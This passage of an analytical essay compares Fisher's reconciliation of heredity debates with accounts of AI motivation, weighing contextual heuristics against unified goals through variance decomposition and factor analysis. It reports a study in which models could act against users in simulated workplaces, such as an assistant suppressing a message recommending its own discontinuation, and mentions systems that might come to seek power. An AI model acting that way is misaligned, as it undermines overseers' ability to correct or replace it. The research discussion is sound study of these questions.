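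Fisher's factors add up to a total, so more factors of the same size make people differ more. The toy model instead depends on a share of votes, so adding heuristics makes the system's behaviour vary less from one context to another.

The toy model also covers only one action, and taking the same action in nearly every situation is closer to a habit than a goal. Someone whose goal is to get to work takes the bus when the train is cancelled. The heuristics would produce this kind of behaviour only if they favoured whichever action led to the same outcome, and the model does not explain how they would come to do so.

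### How heuristics might turn into goals

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed an explanation in *Value systematization* (2023). He argued that an agent may come to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. His clearest human example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare.

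In Ngo's account, an agent balances simplicity against conservatism, by which he means keeping the values it already has. Similar starting points could lead to very different goals, depending on how the agent strikes this balance. An AI system that valued curiosity and access to tools might come to seek power over the world, while one that valued obedience and human morality might come to do what people would have wanted in some ideal setting. Values can also narrow. If a system has learned to acquire resources and then trains only in environments where money is the sole resource, it may end up caring only about money.

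Ngo accepted that the idea was very speculative. He expected AI systems to systematise their values less than people do, and he had no satisfactory way to measure simplicity or conservatism inside a network.

Thane Ruthenis set out a more detailed model in *Value Formation* (2022). It starts with a system that has learned a model of the world and a set of shallow heuristics that each respond to some part of that world and recommend actions with a certain strength. When the environment becomes too complex for fixed responses, training adds a general planner. Training cannot just give the planner the rewarded objective, because the system would lose the practical knowledge stored in its heuristics, so the heuristics direct the planner at first. The planner then works out what each heuristic tends to achieve and treats the answers as clues to its own purpose.

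If two heuristics together keep some third quantity steady, the planner adopts that quantity as its goal and drops the original two. Ruthenis gives the example of a man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows, and concludes on reflection that he really values high status. He would now happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne. If the planner finds no common purpose, it keeps both aims and trades them off according to their strength, so the process may end with one goal or a short list.

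The order of events affects which goal someone infers from their heuristics. Suppose someone enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about them, but panics when a real one is near. In a country with few spiders, that person may decide "I like spiders" and be shocked after moving to a country with many. If all three reactions had been equally common from the start, the person would have reached a more guarded conclusion. Several final goals can therefore be consistent with the same heuristics, which is one reason Ruthenis doubts that developers could choose starting heuristics that reliably lead to a safe goal.

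A shard theorist who commented on Ruthenis's post agreed with parts of it but saw no reason why the heuristics should lose control to the planner, which could remain one of their tools. On this view, the agent uses utility to weigh particular trade-offs, such as ice cream against diamonds, but does not maximise it everywhere. The commenter also asked why a heuristic that values people would ever support a plan in which people die.

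Ruthenis replied that in advanced systems the planner's interpretation of a heuristic has more influence than the heuristic itself. He also thought training would favour a single goal, because a system with one could build whatever heuristics a new environment required. But he conceded that the heuristics would not start this process on their own, so training would have to impose it. His argument therefore depends on how training works, and neither he nor his critic had experimental evidence about that.

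*Contra “Strong Coherence”* makes a related objection. It accepts that agents may avoid plainly wasteful choices, but argues that the pressure to do so acts on their existing values without replacing them with a single ranking of outcomes. As evidence, it notes that evolution selected mammals for reproductive fitness, and drives that were merely useful for fitness became things the animals value for their own sake.

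Ruthenis apparently later gave up his own explanation in a comment on *Value systematization*. He asked why an agent that really values three things would rewrite itself to value a fourth that summarises them. The summary might save time in planning, but the agent would keep checking it against the original three. He now thought people drift towards broad values because they reason in broad terms so often that they forget what the summaries were for. Ngo answered that the original values are often too vague to settle conflicts between them, which gives a capable agent a reason to replace them.

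Fisher's factors remain unchanged however many of them contribute to a person's height. In Ngo's account, and in Ruthenis's original one, old values may lose influence as the new goal takes over. The heuristics account could then be right early in a system's development and the unified-goal account right later. Ruthenis's later view is closer to Fisher's, because in it the parts survive and the broad goal only summarises them.

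### Dividing the variance in behaviour

Fisher's method of dividing variance could be useful even if no one can yet identify individual heuristics. Researchers would give several models the same decision in several contexts and repeat each combination many times. If the sources of variation are independent, then:

total variance = model + context + interaction + chance

The model's share of the variance is large if some models choose differently from others in every context, and the context's share is large if a change of context moves all models in the same direction. Interaction is the variance that arises when models respond differently to the same change of context. Chance is the variance among repetitions of the same test.

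Suppose that models A and B choose a risky option in these shares of trials, and that researchers test C and D separately:

| Model | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 20% |
| C | 80% | 20% |
| D | 20% | 80% |

A is more willing to take risks than B in both contexts. C and D both choose the risky option half the time on average, as do the two contexts, so a comparison of averages would find no difference at all. The division of variance does find one:

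| Source | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 16% | 0% |
| Context | 4% | 0% |
| Interaction | 0% | 36% |
| Chance | 80% | 64% |

One would expect a large interaction between model and context if each model had its own contextual heuristics. Stable goals that differ between models would show up mainly in the model's share of the variance. A large share for context is harder to interpret, because different models may have learned the same heuristics from similar text, or the contexts may simply call for different behaviour.

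*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) comes closest to this design. Hardy and Kim asked 16 language models to rate the teaching in transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, and compared the ratings with how much each teacher's pupils learned. They divided the variance in the error among transcripts, aspects of teaching, models, prompts and the interactions between them. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15 per cent. The models agreed with one another more than with expert raters, which Hardy and Kim attribute largely to their common training on internet text. The study is about judging lessons rather than motives, but in both fields sixteen models that share their mistakes provide much less evidence than sixteen independent ones would.

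Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute studied behaviour closer to motivation. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces where a model could do something its users would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could suppress a message recommending that the assistant be discontinued. The researchers independently varied 12 features of the environments. Six were strategic features, such as a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and its users', which should matter to an agent with aims of its own. The others included the date and the amount of irrelevant text.

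The analysis treats each feature as adding a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds of unsanctioned behaviour, which multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. If the rate is 10 per cent, the odds are 1 to 9. A feature that doubles those odds raises the rate to 18 per cent, and a second such feature raises it to 31 per cent. When the researchers combined the data in one analysis, they gave each pairing of model and environment its own starting level but assumed that a feature had the same effect in all of them.

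In more than 600,000 trials, strategic and non-strategic features explained the behaviour about equally well. More capable models were no more strategic overall, though they tended to be more sensitive to conflicts between goals. An agent that consistently pursued its own goal should have responded mostly to the strategic features, so the near-equal result is some evidence against a unified goal in these settings. It is not strong evidence, because the non-strategic features included instructions against misaligned behaviour, which a goal-directed agent might also take into account. Järviniemi and colleagues describe their classification as a judgement call. Their combined analysis also leaves out how each feature's effect varies across models and environments, which is where contextual heuristics would be easiest to see.

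Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, divide the expression of values differently, among a model's trained tendencies, its context and its reasoning. They put 150,000 survey-style queries to each of 106 models. When they repeated a question, a model's answers varied around a centre characteristic of that model. Most models' answers were further from those of any national population than the most dissimilar national populations were from each other. About 92 per cent of the gap came from differences in average answers and the rest from differences in spread.

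Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models have values of their own. A unified goal would produce a stable centre, but so would the hundred independent heuristics in the toy model.

### One general factor or many small bonds

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he attributed this to a general factor, later called *g*. Each test measured *g* to some degree, along with an ability specific to that test. If *a* and *b* are the correlations of two tests with *g*, the correlation between the tests should be *a* × *b*.

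Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor was unnecessary. He supposed that the mind has a great many small, independent elements, which he later called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose that there are *N* equally important bonds, and that one test uses a proportion *p* of them and the other a proportion *q*. On average they share *Npq* bonds. The variances of the two scores are proportional to *Np* and *Nq*, so:

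correlation = *Npq* / √(*Np* × *Nq*) = √*p* × √*q*

This has the same form as Spearman's result. If one test uses 64 per cent of the bonds and the other 36 per cent, the expected correlation is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. A general factor that correlates 0.8 with one test and 0.6 with the other gives the same figure. Thomson's model can match Spearman's for any number of tests if each test uses a proportion of the bonds equal to the square of its correlation with *g*. The correlations therefore cannot show whether people have one general ability or thousands of small ones.

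AI researchers have begun to use Spearman's kind of analysis. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) reduces 31 measures of how agents work, such as how often they move from evaluating to planning, to two factors that account for 78 per cent of the variance. Some of the correlations are built in because several of the measures overlap. Planning, for example, is measured over the whole task and again in its early, middle and late stages. Even if the measures were distinct, many small tendencies that each affected several of them could produce the same factors, so the factors don't establish that agents have two underlying drives.

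Fisher's success did not remove this problem from genetics. *The gene's-eye view of quantitative genetics* (2025) calls it convenient that the infinitesimal model can predict how a trait evolves without knowledge of its genetic architecture. A successful prediction therefore reveals little about that architecture. Geneticists learned about it from crosses, and later from DNA.

Thomson and Spearman could not test directly whether a mind has separate parts. AI researchers are better placed because they can copy a model exactly, run the copies in different contexts and alter the network's internal activity. If they could switch off one tendency and leave the rest of the behaviour intact, that would support the existence of separate parts in a way that correlations alone cannot.

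### Where the comparison with heredity breaks down

Fisher explained why people in a population differ, and warned against applying his percentages to an individual, but the question about AI usually concerns one system. If every company trained its models to pursue the same goal, and that goal determined every choice they made, the models would not differ. The model's share of the variance would then be zero, as heredity's was among East's first-generation tobacco hybrids.

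Researchers can study a single system by treating contexts as the population. But they choose the contexts themselves, and nothing like a freely mating population determines which ones to include or how often. Adding a dozen unusual situations to a test could greatly increase the share of variation due to context, even if the system stayed the same.

Heuristics also have no known law like segregation, which let Fisher calculate how much variance relatives share. Without such a law, nobody can calculate how strongly two heuristics should be correlated, or which of them a model will keep after further training. The correlation of 0.1 in the toy model is an assumption, and changing it to 0.01 would raise the share of contexts in which the system acts from about 82 to about 98 per cent.

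The nearest thing to segregation in the literature is Ruthenis's suggestion, in *Value Formation*, that an agent could split a combined goal back into its original parts if the goal turns out to rest on a mistake. For example, someone who loses a religious faith might remember that it had provided a sense of community, and look for that elsewhere. If AI systems did this, the return of the old tendencies would show that they had never blended, as the return of wrinkled peas did for Mendel. But Ruthenis is only proposing what could happen, and there are no ratios to check.

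Mendelian factors stay constant under selection, but an AI system's heuristics may not. The system could revise them by reflecting on its own behaviour, and further training could strengthen some and remove others. Ngo suggests that new situations might trigger such a change, and compares this to a politician who thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning an election. Tests carried out before the change could not be relied on to show how the system would behave afterwards.

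The two accounts may also predict the same behaviour in every context that researchers have tested but different behaviour in one that they have not. In the toy model, suppose that 30 of the hundred independent heuristics stop voting in a new kind of context because it doesn't resemble the situations that trained them. Each of the other 70 still votes for the action half the time, and the system still needs 36 votes to act. It then acts in about 45 per cent of such contexts, compared with 99.8 per cent when all hundred can vote. A system with a unified goal would still act wherever the action served that goal. Developers care most about rare, high-stakes situations, which are the hardest to test in advance.

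### Applying the five conditions

Fisher's reconciliation suggested five conditions, and the two accounts of AI motivation do not yet meet most of them.

1. Both sets of findings survive. This condition looks the most promising. Trhlik and colleagues found consistency and sensitivity to context in the same models, so the two are compatible as observations. But most of the evidence comes from what models state in answer to questions, and tests of their actions could still overturn either finding.

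2. A stated rule combines the parts. Shard theory gives no formula for how heuristics combine. Ruthenis admits that he could not find a compact general description of how conflicts between aims are resolved. The rule used by Järviniemi and colleagues is exact and they fitted it to real data, but it adds up features of the environment and not heuristics inside a model.

3. One side's regularities are derived from the other's units. The toy model derives consistent behaviour from heuristics, but the heuristics are imaginary. A real derivation would begin with heuristics that researchers had identified in a particular model, and calculate how closely a utility function should fit that model's choices. It is not even clear which side should supply the units. Ngo points out that an agent with one abstract value can store useful rules of thumb and follow them in most cases, so a unified goal could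 also give rise to contextual heuristics.

4. New data can test the joint model. Researchers could measure the effects of two contexts separately and predict what happens when they occur together. If a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of trials, one feature doubles the odds and another triples them, the rule of addition predicts odds of 6 to 9, or 40 per cent, for both. A rate far from that would mean that the tendencies interact. Järviniemi and colleagues varied their features independently and published their transcripts, so other researchers could look for such failures now. A test of the joint model would then have to use contexts that played no part in fitting it.

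5. Each side drops identifiable claims. Supporters of a unified goal would have to abandon the idea that a capable system must contain one objective separate from its other tendencies. Supporters of heuristics would have to stop treating a mixture of values as a reason to expect safe behaviour. Ngo has already argued against that inference, because a coalition of shards could leave some of the others with almost no influence, including the ones that developers were relying on. Neither side as a whole has made its concession.
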